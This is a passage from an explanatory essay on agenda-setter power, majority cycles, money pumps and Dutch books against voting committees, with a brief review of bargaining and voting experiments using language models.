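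Their general result depends on a condition they call manipulability. For every option other than the setter's favourite, there must be another that both the setter and a majority of voters strictly prefer. In the example, the setter and a majority prefer B to C, A to B, and D to A. If there are finitely many options and nobody is indifferent between any two, the setter can get their favourite from every starting point, given enough rounds, if and only if this condition holds. One round fewer than the number of options is always enough.

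This is consistent with Shepsle and Weingast because the two models give the setter different powers. Under a fixed agenda, the next proposal is the same whichever way the last vote went, while a setter who proposes in real time can choose it after seeing the result. In the example, the setter proposes A if the voters accept B, and proposes B again if they reject it. The voters accept the first proposal because they fear where proposing B again would lead.

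In return, the real-time setter gives up the ability to commit to a proposal that they won't want to make when the time comes. Ali and colleagues show this with a second example, in which A beats all the other options, D beats B, and B beats C. The status quo and the setter's preferences are the same as before. With a fixed agenda, the setter can get D by announcing D and then B. Rejecting D would lead to B, and a majority prefers D to B. In real time, the voters know that if they reject D, the setter will propose A next, since the setter prefers A to B. A majority prefers A to D, so the voters reject D and get A. Manipulability fails here because no option is better than A for both the setter and a majority.

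When the options are points in a space, whether the condition holds depends on the number of dimensions. On a line, it fails at every point between the setter's ideal point and the median member's, because any move that helps one of them hurts the other. On a plane, it fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the area enclosed by the members' ideal points. The roads-and-schools committee therefore has some protection against an outsider with extreme aims who proposes in real time. With Euclidean preferences and three or more dimensions, the condition almost always holds.

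The third dimension matters because it widens the choice of small moves at right angles to the direction the setter wants to go. From any point other than the setter's ideal point, such moves leave the setter almost no worse off. In three dimensions they form a plane, and the members' wishes on a plane almost never balance, so a majority favours one of these moves. Tilting that move slightly towards the setter's ideal point makes the setter better off too, without losing the majority. In two dimensions these moves form only a line, and at some points a median member can block movement both ways.

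A setter can therefore gain by adding an issue to the decision, even one already settled the way they want. Adding money also helps the setter. Ali and colleagues prove that any decision becomes manipulable when proposals can include payments between participants, and that three rounds are then enough to manipulate it under majority rule. With five members, for example, the setter needs only three votes, so each round can take away two members' shares. The result extends to any voting rule that gives no single member a veto.

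The number of rounds still matters when there are no payments. With k rounds, the setter can get only outcomes that k successive majority votes could reach from the status quo, so the limit of d + 2kr still applies. The setter's power also depends on a known deadline. Suppose the four-option vote has no deadline and stops only when the setter proposes no change or loses a vote. If the group adopted A, the setter would go on to D. A majority prefers B to D, so once the group has B, it rejects A, and B stands. Starting from C, the setter can therefore get only B. A setter never does better with unlimited rounds than with a single one, which gives setters a reason to invent deadlines. Voters don't need to know the deadline from the start. With payments, it is enough for them to learn it three rounds in advance.

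### One offer and a fixed fallback

British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo to the vote last. Any other option must beat it to win, so the outcome is at most d + 2r from the centre. For the committee starting from the centre, that limit is 2.3. Foresight does not change the limit, because no vote follows the last one. Feld and colleagues point out that the setter would do just as well to pick their favourite among the options that beat the status quo and present it as a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

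Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, study an agenda setter in decisions on public spending. The setter proposes an amount, and if the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the setter doesn't control. The law might set the fallback at last year's spending, or at zero.

Suppose the median voter wants to spend 100 million and judges other amounts by their distance from that. If the fallback is 80 million, this voter will accept any amount from 80 million to 120 million. The upper limit rises to 150 million if the fallback is 50 million, and to 200 million if it is zero. In general, when the fallback q is below the median voter's ideal amount m, the setter can get up to 2m − q. A setter who wants as much spending as possible does better when the fallback is worse for the voters. If the fallback is 100 million,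 the setter can't increase spending.

A bad status quo also helps the setter when the group is deciding two issues at once. The farther the roads-and-schools committee moved from what its members wanted, the more proposals could win the next vote. The group is safer if its fallback is a reasonable outcome that the setter can't change.

Another approach is to let the members decide who makes proposals. In *Propose or Vote*, Gersbach (2025) studies a procedure for choosing among options on a line, in which each member chooses either to propose or to vote. If only one member proposes, that proposal is adopted. If several propose, the procedure draws two of their proposals at random, and only the members who chose to vote decide between them.

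With an odd number of members, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member makes a proposal, which is their own ideal point. Among the subagents that want to work 2, 5 and 9 hours, if the one that wants 9 were the only proposer, the one that wants 5 could propose 5 hours and win the vote of the one that wants 2. With an even number, more extreme outcomes are possible. For members at −4, −3, 3 and 4, Gersbach finds an equilibrium in which the two outermost members propose and a coin flip decides between them. He suggests adding an artificial voter to make the number odd.

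### Experiments with people

The economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine tried out agenda control in their own flying club, as they describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). The club had to choose the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and were able to shape the agenda, and the club chose the fleet they favoured. They concluded that control of the agenda alone can sometimes be enough to control a group's decision, but that nobody yet knew how wide the range of such cases was. One meeting can't show that the agenda determined the result, since the club might have chosen the same fleet under another agenda.

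Other experiments have tested what committees do when nobody has a monopoly on proposals. In Fiorina and Plott's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978), five-member committees chose a point on a two-dimensional board by majority vote, and that point determined how much each member earned. The researchers tested models from economics, sociology, political science and game theory against the results. The most accurate prediction was that a committee would choose the unbeaten point, which game theorists call the core, if there was one. When there was no unbeaten point, the committees' choices were less scattered than some of the theory would suggest.

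Later results weaken the first of these findings more than the second. Richard McKelvey and Peter Ordeshook reported in *Experiments on the Core* (1981) that, when members could talk freely, committees' choices depended on more than whether an unbeaten point existed. Jan Sauermann reused two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences in *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016), but had each committee make several decisions. Over time, the committees drifted away from the unbeaten point. But as in earlier work, decisions were not noticeably less stable when there was no unbeaten point.

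These experiments provide little evidence about agenda control, because the members did not face a setter who knew their preferences and alone decided what came to a vote.

### Experiments with language models

In Fuad Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), GPT-4.1 bargained on behalf of three groups. Each group had its own representative, with instructions to maximise that group's payoff. The agenda setter, one of the three, made an opening offer. The other two replied with counteroffers, and the setter then put a single final offer to a vote. If the offer failed, every group got a fallback payoff.

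Twelve of the games involved a conflict of interest. Each had eight possible plans, and exactly one would leave all three groups better off than the fallback. Ali ran each game under both majority rule and unanimity. Under each rule, the setter saw only the counteroffers in one version and also the accompanying messages in the other, which gave 24 final offers per rule. Fifteen passed under majority rule, and each left at least one group worse off than the fallback. Only two passed under unanimity, and both left all three groups better off.

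The setter needed only one other vote under majority rule, so it could win a majority at the third group's expense. Requiring three yes votes would have blocked all 15 harmful deals, given the votes actually cast. But unanimity did not make the representatives look for the compromise. They did not propose it in any of their 24 counteroffers under that rule, and the setter put it to a final vote only twice.

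In a further experiment, Fuad Ali used another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 60 games with four plans and a unanimity rule. Two of the plans benefited everyone, and in every game the representative most at risk asked for one of them. In one game, the fallback gave the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that gave them 51, 58 and 60, but the setter offered one that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second representative voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The setter could have got 57 points from another plan that also benefited all three groups.

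The setter offered a plan that benefited everyone in only 6 of the 60 games, although picking a plan at random would have done so about half the time. When the setter also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Across both versions, all 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and the representative who stood to lose rejected all 83 of the others. The setter could see every group's payoffs throughout, so it had the information that McKelvey's setter needs but often failed to use it. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which may make better use of the same position.

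Each of these votes was on a single final offer, so the voters had nothing to look ahead to. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of a separate question, whether language models vote sincerely when they could gain by doing otherwise. The test consists of 600 small elections with five voters, three to five options and five voting rules. The model receives its own true ranking and everyone else's ballots, and then casts a vote. A program checks every ballot the model could have cast to see whether an insincere one would have produced a better result for the model. An insincere ballot would have done so in exactly half of the elections.

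The paper sets out the test but reports no results for language models. Its baseline is a ballot picked at random, which improves the result in 22% of the elections where improvement is possible. The rate is also about 22% for the Copeland rule, which picks the option with the most pairwise wins and so comes closest to pairwise majority voting. It is 13% for the Borda count and 30% for instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places.

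Those differences are a poor guide to which voting rules a trained system can easily manipulate. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically with limited information about the other ballots. The Borda count was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant-runoff voting comparatively hard, the reverse of the order for random ballots. A high score on the new test would not show that a model can resist an agenda setter, because the test involves a single vote with all the other ballots known. A voter facing a setter in real time also has to predict what the setter will propose next.

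## Whether a voting committee can be pumped for money

An agenda setter who can lead a group round a majority cycle may also be able to charge for each step. Philosophers first discussed this danger for individuals. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes the original example, which Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published in 1955. Mr. S. prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full professorship. His department head, who knows this, charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate and another $25 to move from associate to full professor. The head then offers to make him an assistant professor again for another $25. If Mr. S. pays, he is back where he started with $75 less, and the head can begin another round.

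A money pump is a series of trades that the chooser accepts as improvements but that leads back to the start with less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) uses such cases to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. He requires that the chooser know from the start which offers are coming and still pay for an option they could have had for free. Without that knowledge, the chooser might lose money to someone better informed without being irrational.

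Gustafsson argues that a person who prefers X to Y must prefer it by some margin, so they would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to have X instead. They could give up money, time or effort, since any loss works if it makes an option worse in one respect and no better in any other.

Gustafsson also mentions majority rule as a source of cyclic preferences in one person. A dedicated democrat who always prefers what most people prefer will have cyclic preferences whenever the majority preference is cyclic. The same applies to a composite agent that chooses by majority vote among its subagents.

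### The argument for a committee

We can state the committee's version of the argument as six premises.

1. The committee chooses between options by majority vote, two at a time.
2. Its members' rankings produce a majority cycle.
3. The members vote sincerely.
4. One party controls which offers the committee receives.
5. Each fee is smaller than the gain to every member of the majority that supports the move.
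6. Nothing stops the committee from returning to an option it gave up earlier.

If all six hold, whoever controls the offers can lead the committee around the cycle repeatedly and collect a fee at each step.

Suppose the three subagents from the first example start with A, and the setter charges each subagent 0.1 for every move, regardless of how it voted. The table shows how much each subagent values the current option, minus the fees it has paid so far.

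| Move | In favour | Subagent 1 | Subagent 2 | Subagent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at A | – | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A to C | 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| C to B | 1 and 2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| B to A | 1 and 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 5.1 |

After the full cycle, the subagents have A again and each is 0.3 poorer. The three options have the same total value before fees, so each vote lowers the total by the 0.3 that the setter collects. Mr. S. regards each trade as an improvement when he makes it, but here only the two winners in each vote do, and the loser loses more than they gain together. Anyone who objects to adding up the utilities of different subagents can ignore the last column, since each subagent ends up worse off by its own standard.

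The setter could charge much more than 0.1. Each winner gains 1 from a move, so the move will pass at any fee below 1, and a fee of 0.9 costs each subagent 2.7 per cycle. Charging only those who vote in favour wouldn't stop the pump, because each subagent is in the majority twice per cycle and would still lose 0.2 at a fee of 0.1, instead of 0.3.

### Selling the way back

The roads-and-schools committee is harder to charge as it moves away from the centre, because its members gain little from each vote. We assume a member's utility is minus the distance from its ideal point, so that moving one unit closer is worth one unit of money. The setter needs two votes, so the fee has to stay below the smaller of the two winners' gains.

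| Move | Fee per member must be below |
|---|---|
| (2, 1.15) to (2, −1.1) | 0.025 |
| (2, −1.1) to (−1.9, 1.18) | 0.042 |
| (−1.9, 1.18) to (5.85, 5.65) | 0.072 |
| (5.85, 5.65) to (5.85, −5.6) | 0.035 |
| (5.85, −5.6) to (−7.7, 2.25) | 0.069 |
| (−7.7, 2.25) back to (2, 1.15) | 7.47 |

The setter can collect at most about 0.24 per member from the five outward votes combined. The return is worth 5.7 to member 1, 9.6 to member 2 and nearly 7.5 to member 3, so under majority rule the setter can charge about 7.4 per member for it, with member 1 voting against. If the return needed everyone's consent, the setter could charge only about 5.7 per member.

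Almost all the money therefore comes from the last sale, which has little to do with cycles. A single person with consistent preferences would also pay a lot to leave a very bad position, but would not have moved there in five steps that each looked like a small improvement. Requiring unanimity would also have kept the committee at the centre, since every outward move left at least one member worse off. It protects the committee much less once the committee is far from the centre.

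The last sale also weakens the earlier defence of ignoring gains below 0.1. Members who do this reject every outward proposal, but a setter with some cash can pay each of them 0.1 for each outward move that passes. This costs 0.5 per member over the five votes, and the setter recovers about 7.4. Paying members also works when the smallest coin is larger than the outward fees. Alternatively, the setter can charge the coin only with some probability, as Gustafsson suggests for choosers who care only about amounts above a certain size. A one-in-ten chance of paying 0.1 has an expected cost of 0.01, which is low enough for all five votes.

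### Steering and draining

McKelvey's theorem is about steering a group, which means getting it to adopt the outcome the agenda setter wants. Draining a group means taking resources from it and leaving it with what it already had. A setter who only wants schools closed has no reason to lead the committee back to the centre, while one who only wants money doesn't care which option the committee holds in the meantime.

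*How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) lists the money pump and agenda manipulation as separate penalties of cyclic choice, and gives an example in which only agenda manipulation is possible. Three runners meet in two-person races. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 65% of the time. Someone who always bets on the likelier winner therefore chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If the planned race is A against B, the bettor might pay to replace it with another, but the payments stop once the race is C against A, because no other race offers better odds. Whoever draws up the schedule can still favour a particular runner.

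The three subagents have no such stopping point, because whichever option they hold, some majority wants another one. They can lose money even if nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose they repeatedly get a random offer of one of the other two options, at 0.1 each per move. A majority always prefers exactly one of those two to what they hold, so on average they accept half the offers and each lose 0.05 per offer. The random offers could come from circumstances, and the loss could be time spent switching tasks. A person driven by such subagents who keeps putting down work to eat and putting down food to sleep would lose time this way, and nobody would profit.

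On the roads-and-schools plane, by contrast, random proposals would not lead the committee far from the center. The assumption that one party controls the offers therefore matters much more in a space of options than in a simple three-way cycle.

Competition can also limit the committee's losses. If several sellers can arrange the same move, they can undercut each other until the fee only covers their costs. The committee still loses whatever the switching itself uses up.

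A committee could refuse to return to earlier options. Bar-Hillel and Margalit point out that the comparisons end if each defeated option is eliminated, but that their order can then decide the winner. The three subagents would pay at most two fees, and the agenda setter would choose which option they ended up with.

### What foresight prevents

Mr. S. could also see what the department head is planning. Suppose the three subagents know that the setter will offer C for A, then B for C, then A for B, each at a price of 0.1 per member, and that the offers end as soon as they refuse one. They can then reason backwards from the last offer.

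- If they ever hold B, subagents 1 and 3 will vote to pay for A.
- If they hold C, accepting B would therefore lead to A. Subagents 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so they refuse.
- At the start, accepting C therefore means keeping it. Subagents 2 and 3 prefer C to A by 1, which is more than the fee, so they accept.

The committee pays one fee and stops at C. Subagent 1 is much worse off than at the start, but a majority got the option it paid for, and nobody paid to keep an option they already had. The committee has therefore been steered a little, but it hasn't been pumped for money.

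Making a plan isn't enough to avoid paying. Gustafsson considers choosers who pick the best plan at the start but ignore the possibility that they will later abandon it. Circular preferences leave no best option, so he lets them choose anything in the uncovered set. A, B and C all qualify. A with a fee doesn't, because free A beats it and also beats everything it beats. If the subagents plan to end with B, they accept the first two offers. By then they can only choose between B and A with a fee, and a majority prefers A with a fee, so they pay for A.

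### Offers that come back

The foresighted committee escapes the money pump because the seller stops making offers once it refuses one. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz removed this escape by having the seller persist after a refusal. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty, 2014) describes a version in which an ice-cream seller announces exactly three offers and repeats any offer the customer refuses.

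The setter offers the subagents C whenever they hold A, B whenever they hold C, and A whenever they hold B. The table shows where they end up.

| Option they hold | One offer left | Two offers left | Three offers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C | B | A |
| C | B | A | C |
| B | A | C | B |

The last offer always passes, because a majority prefers the new option. If the committee holds A with two offers left, accepting leads to C and then to B, while refusing leads to C. A majority prefers B to C, so the committee accepts. With three offers left, accepting leads back to A with three fees, and refusing leads to B with two. Subagents 1 and 3 prefer A, even with the extra fee. The committee therefore accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, having paid 0.3 per member.

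The same reasoning works for any announced number of offers, because refusing one leaves the committee one step behind, and some majority always prefers to be one step further on. Thirty offers would cost each subagent 3, as much as its favourite option is worth to it. A setter who proposes in real time steers foresighted voters in much the same way. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), such a setter does best by treating each round as if it were the last.

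A well-known difficulty with this kind of backward reasoning is that it requires the chooser to expect rational choices in the future, even after choices that are irrational by the same reasoning. Dougherty finds that Rabinowicz overlooked a point in the three-offer version where this matters. Someone who has refused the first offer already has evidence of one mistake, and still has to predict how they will handle the third. After two mistakes, it may be hard to attribute both to bad luck.

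Gustafsson shows how such doubts can block the pump. Suppose the subagents expect that, if they accept C at the first offer, they will foolishly refuse both remaining offers and be stuck with C. If they refuse it, they expect to go on to C and then B. A majority prefers B to C, so the committee refuses the first offer. Accepting would have been a mistake, so the foolish refusals they predicted would occur only after a mistake. The committee ends with B and pays two fees, but it doesn't pay for what it already had.

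A committee may be more exposed to this problem than a single person. Each vote in the cycle passes by two to one, so one unpredictable member can change the result. Each member therefore has to trust the others as well as its own later judgement.

### Paying at the start

The Upfront Money Pump in *Money-Pump Arguments* avoids the difficulty by putting the payment first, and it applies to a committee almost unchanged. The subagents hold A, and the setter announces up to three votes. The first proposal to pass takes effect and ends the voting.

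1. Keep A and pay 0.1 each.
2. Switch to B for free.
3. Switch to C for free.

If all three proposals fail, the subagents keep A for free. But if the third vote takes place, subagents 2 and 3 will choose C over A. The second vote is therefore effectively between B and C, and subagents 1 and 2 will choose B. So the first vote is effectively between A with a fee and B, and subagents 1 and 3 vote to pay, as they would have for any fee below 1.

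All three subagents would rather refuse every proposal and keep A. Yet each deciding vote is correct, given what will happen if the proposal fails.

Because the matter ends with the first vote, the argument can assume less about future rationality. It doesn't require predicting how the committee would behave after a mistake. Suppose the committee could reach the third vote without anyone having made a mistake. The subagents would then choose C, so subagents 1 and 2 should have accepted B in the second vote. Reaching the third vote therefore requires a mistake. Now suppose the committee could reach the second vote without a mistake. It would then accept B, so subagents 1 and 3 should have agreed to pay in the first vote. Refusing to pay is therefore a mistake.

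For a single person, this argument requires only that they stay rational and trust themselves to do so. For a committee, it requires the stronger assumption that members know one another's rankings and expect one another to vote accordingly. Subagent 1 will refuse to pay if it wrongly believes that the committee would keep A in a third vote.

Sincere voters would not pay either. They unanimously prefer A without a fee to A with one. They then reject B, which loses to A, and accept C, which beats A. The setter steers them to C but earns nothing. A setter who wants money therefore has to know whether the members look ahead, because the upfront pump works only if they do, while the pump that works on sincere voters can fail if they do.

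The upfront pump is an ordinary successive agenda, and it would fail under a fixed amendment agenda. Under an amendment agenda, foresighted voters never adopt an option that the status quo covers, and the status quo always covers a version of itself with a fee attached. Everyone prefers the free version, so it beats the version with the fee and everything that version beats. The setter can still steer the committee under this procedure, but can't make it pay to stay at the status quo.

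With a longer successive agenda, the total fee has no fixed limit. Suppose the last proposal is C for 0.9 per member, the one before it is B for 1.8, the one before that is A for 2.7, and so on around the cycle. Each proposal costs 0.9 more than the next, but a majority prefers it to the next by 1 before fees. An agenda of 30 such proposals opens with an offer to keep A for 27 per member, and foresighted subagents accept. *Money-Pump Arguments* contains a similar extension in which the chooser pays over a million dollars. That extension assumes that preferences stay the same as the price rises. In practice, money becomes more valuable to members as they run out of it, and at some point they would refuse to pay another 0.9 for a move worth 1.

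### Ways out of the upfront pump

A single binding promise would defeat the short version. Suppose subagent 3 commits to voting against C in the third vote. Subagent 1 also opposes C, so A would survive that vote. Knowing this, subagents 1 and 3 reject B in the second vote, and everyone refuses to pay in the first. Subagent 3 ends up 0.1 better off than if it had paid. But if the third vote did come, subagent 3 would prefer to break its promise and get C, so the promise works only if subagent 3 can't break it.

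This pump depends heavily on the setter's monopoly over proposals. If any member can move, before the setter's first vote, to keep A for free and close the discussion, the motion passes unanimously, because the alternative is to keep A and pay a fee.

Another response is that members may dislike being exploited. Paying to keep A when it could have been free may feel worse than having A and a little less money. If the insult lowers the value of that outcome to subagent 1 by more than 0.9, it prefers B and votes against paying. Gustafsson objects that if we may redescribe outcomes without restriction, no behaviour will count as inconsistent. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, and he argues that here it isn't. His reply is fair in an argument about rationality, but the setter still can't collect from subagents that resent the fee enough to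 vote against it, even if their resentment is irrational.

### Several decisions at once

In the pumps so far, the setter needs the votes to come in a particular order. Dougherty's version doesn't depend on looking ahead. His customer, Jones, starts with a pint of each of three flavours and gets three offers to swap one flavour for another for a fee. She prefers to make each swap whatever she does about the other two, so she accepts all three. She ends up with one pint of each flavour, as before, and less money.

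Suppose the three subagents have planned A for Monday, B for Tuesday and C for Wednesday, and each values a plan by adding up its values for the three days. The setter offers to change Monday to C, Tuesday to A and Wednesday to B, charging each subagent 0.1 per change. Subagents 2 and 3 vote for the first change, 1 and 3 for the second, and 1 and 2 for the third. The new plan still has one day of each option, so it is still worth 6 to every subagent, but each has paid 0.3.

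Neither the order of the votes nor foresight makes a difference, because the result on one day doesn't affect what anyone wants on another. The votes could even take place at the same time. The setter doesn't have to repeat any offers or return the committee to an option it gave up.

Dougherty notes two limits to his argument. First, preferences for one item must not depend on the others, which he can't simply assume for a person with circular tastes in ice cream. A committee meets this condition more easily, since ordinary members who value each day separately are enough. Second, the argument fails if one decision affects another, which can happen when members trade votes. If subagent 3 gives up Monday's change, subagent 1 Tuesday's and subagent 2 Wednesday's, all three changes fail and everyone saves 0.3. But each could gain 0.9 by breaking the deal while the others keep it.

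*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (Rabinowicz 2014) suggests that setups of this kind can exploit a competent chooser only if the chooser decides the issues separately instead of together. This fits the three-day plan, since the subagents would unanimously reject all three changes as a package. But deciding together isn't enough if they still compare packages by majority vote, because the packages themselves form a cycle. A majority prefers the Monday change alone to no changes, the Monday and Tuesday changes to the Monday change alone, and all three changes to just those two, but everyone prefers no changes to all three. To benefit from deciding together, the committee needs either a restricted set of packages or a different way of comparing them.

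### Dutch books against groups

A Dutch book is a set of individually acceptable bets that together guarantee a loss whatever happens. It is the equivalent, for beliefs, of a money pump. Groups are easy to exploit this way when their members share money but bet separately. Suppose a husband thinks the probability of rain is 70% and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookmaker can sell him a bet that pays $10 if it rains, charging $7, then buy the same bet from her for $5 and keep $2 of the couple's money. Neither spouse is inconsistent, and the bookmaker may know no more about the weather than they do.

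*A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (Bovens and Rabinowicz, 2009) asks whether a group can be pumped for money even if its members start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and trust one another to do so. Three players put on hats in the dark, each black or white on the toss of a coin. The chance that the hats are not all the same colour is 3/4, so a bet that pays $4 in that case is worth $3, and the group buys it from a bookmaker at that price. Then the lights go on, and each player sees the other two hats but not their own. At least one player must see two hats of the same colour, and for that player the probability is now 1/2. The bookmaker offers to buy the bet back for $2. If that player sells, the group loses $1 whatever the colours of the hats.

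The trap fails because the effect of offering to sell depends on whether all three hats match. Suppose Alice sees two hats of the same colour. If her own is different, nobody else will want to sell, so her offer alone costs the group $2. If all three match, the others also see two matching hats and are just as willing to sell, so the group can make its $2 without her. When Alice expects the others to volunteer whenever they see matching hats, holding back raises the group's expected gain from this second bet from zero to $1.

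Selfish players have a reason to hold back too. In the good case, all three volunteer and the bookmaker picks one at random, so Alice has only a one-in-three chance of gaining $2. In the bad case, she is certain to lose $2. Her expected loss is 67 cents. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that the players are rational not to offer to sell, even though each bet matches somebody's beliefs.

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2011), in *Bets on Hats*, found another equilibrium for players who care about the group, in which everyone volunteers for the bet no matter which hats they see. No player can improve the outcome alone, because the others will volunteer anyway. They rejected this equilibrium because it doesn't survive small mistakes. If there is any chance that the others fail to volunteer, a player who sees two different hats should hold back, knowing that the bet will lose. They also accepted that the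 Dutch book works when only one member could be willing to take the second bet, as with the husband and wife.

The hat players avoid losing money because they have private information and can leave the deal to one another. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare their problem with that of a jury that must be unanimous to convict. A vote for innocence changes the verdict only if everyone else has voted guilty, in which case the others probably have evidence of guilt. A juror can therefore learn something by imagining that their vote decides the case.

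The three subagents learn nothing in this way, because they already know one another's rankings and disagree only about what they want. Each vote in the cycle passes by two to one, so it needs both supporters. In a larger committee, a single vote may not matter. With ten subagents for each ranking, every move passes by 20 to 10, and if everybody refused, no subagent could change the result by switching its vote. Universal refusal is therefore also an equilibrium, but it fails the same test of small mistakes. If there is some chance that the others split so evenly that one vote decides the result, a subagent that prefers the move even with its fee does better to vote for it.

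## Whether a group must have consistent preferences

A committee that pays for each step around a majority-vote cycle returns to its original option with less money, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Most people would call a person who did this irrational. Economists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether the same standard applies to a group.

### Arrow's two reasons

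Arrow required a group's ranking to be free of cycles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he first argued, in 1951, that the ranking had to be consistent to reflect rational choice. In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), the economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow for applying a property of individual choice to groups. In 1963, Arrow defended the requirement differently, arguing that a consistent ranking makes a group's choice independent of the path that leads to it.

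Charles Plott developed this idea in 1973, after Arrow had left it undeveloped. Plott considered a group that divides its options into smaller sets, chooses from each set and then chooses among the winners. The procedure is path-independent if every division leads to the same final choice. Majority voting among the three subagents is not path-independent. If they start with the sets {A, B} and {B, C}, the winners are A and B, and A then beats B. If they start with {A, C} and {B, C}, the winners are C and B, and B then beats C.

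Buchanan's objection is weaker against this second reason than against the first, because the second doesn't depend on the group having preferences. Any member who doesn't control the agenda has their own reason to dislike a rule under which the agenda determines the result.

But path independence requires less than a fully consistent ranking. Plott showed that transitive strict preferences are enough, even if ties are not transitive. Suppose the group prefers one option to another only when subagents 1 and 2 both do, and otherwise treats the options as tied. Both subagents prefer B to C but disagree about how A compares with each, so A ties with B and with C even though the group prefers B to C. However the group divides the options, it eliminates C and keeps A and B.

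The weaker requirement doesn't help much, though. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that any rule that meets it, along with Arrow's other conditions, gives special power to a fixed set of members, whom he called oligarchs. The group prefers whatever all the oligarchs prefer, and it never prefers one option to another if any oligarch ranks them the other way round. In the example, the oligarchs are subagents 1 and 2, and they eliminate C, subagent 3's favourite. If subagent 3 becomes an oligarch too, all three options tie and the rule gives no guidance.

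### Letting the losers win later

Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the objection to Arrow in their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. In the chapter *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, they argue that only individuals choose. A group decision results from combining those choices under a rule, so there is no reason to expect a series of such decisions to be orderly. They also argue that order would not necessarily be desirable even if a change of rules could produce it.

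Buchanan even saw an advantage in cycles. He recalls in *Public Choice* (Buchanan 2003) that he thought a single stable winner would permanently impose the majority's will on everyone else, whereas a cycle lets members of the minority join a majority later. In the example with three subagents, a permanent A is worth 3 to subagent 1, 2 to subagent 3 and 1 to subagent 2. If the group instead keeps moving round the cycle and spends equal time on each option, all three average 2. Even with a fee of 0.1 for each move and one move per period, subagent 2 averages 1.9, compared with 1 under a permanent A.

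Nicholas Miller applied a similar idea to whole political systems. Pluralist theories of democracy hold that some patterns of preference make a democracy stable and others threaten it. In *Pluralism and Social Choice* (1983), Miller points out that the patterns these theories consider stabilising are essentially the ones that make majority decisions unstable. People who lose today have a reason to keep accepting the system if they can hope to win later. He therefore suggests that unstable decisions may help keep the system stable, and that consistency may be the wrong ideal for a group.

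Miller (1992) gives a simple proof of part of this argument in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*. Suppose the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent between any two options. If one voter is on the winning side of every pairwise vote, the majority preference is the same as that voter's ranking, and if one voter is always on the losing side, it is the reverse of that voter's ranking. In both cases the majority preference contains no cycle. Therefore, if a group has a cycle, no voter wins every pairwise vote or loses every one.

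A group with at least four options can also avoid permanent winners and losers without a cycle. In Miller's example, three voters have these rankings.

| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | X, V, Y, Z |
| 2 | Y, V, X, Z |
| 3 | Z, V, Y, X |

The majority ranks the options V, Y, X, Z, with no cycle. Each voter loses the vote between V and their own favourite but wins the votes between V and the other two options.

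However, the proof is about individual votes, and people mostly care about the final outcome. Miller himself doubts that it matters much if someone whose favourite wins in the end has lost a few votes along the way. Someone can also win votes and still end up with a bad outcome. Suppose subagent 1 sets the agenda every day and always gets A by opening with B against C. Subagent 2 wins the first vote every day but always ends up with A, its least favourite option. It never gets a turn despite the cycle, because subagent 1 decides where the voting stops.

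If the aim is to take turns, the group can agree to have A on Monday, B on Tuesday and C on Wednesday. Every subagent then gets the same average of 2, and nobody has to pay for a vote. Like Buchanan's rotation, this works only for decisions that come up repeatedly.

Taking turns in the majority can also leave everyone worse off, as an example Tullock published in 1959 suggests. Farmers vote on repairs to their local roads, and all of them share the cost. Suppose there are three farmers, and each repair costs 3 in total but is worth only 2.5 to the farmer who uses the road. Farmers 1 and 2 vote to repair both of their roads. Each of them pays 2 for a repair worth 2.5, while farmer 3 pays 2 and gets nothing. If each pair of farmers does this once, every farmer gains 0.5 both times they are in the majority and loses 2 the one time they are not. All three end up 1 worse off than if nobody had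 repaired anything.

### Giving up transitivity or changing the rule

In 1970 the decision theorist Peter Fishburn went further than Buchanan and argued that the demand for transitivity is itself irrational. In a passage that Bar-Hillel and Margalit quote, he calls transitivity "unreasonable and untenable" as a general requirement for social choice, because majority rule can't always meet it.

The conflict can arise even when majorities are very large. Suppose twelve subagents rank twelve options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option. Every option then loses to the one before it in the circle by eleven votes to one. Any consistent ranking for the group must overrule at least one of these majorities.

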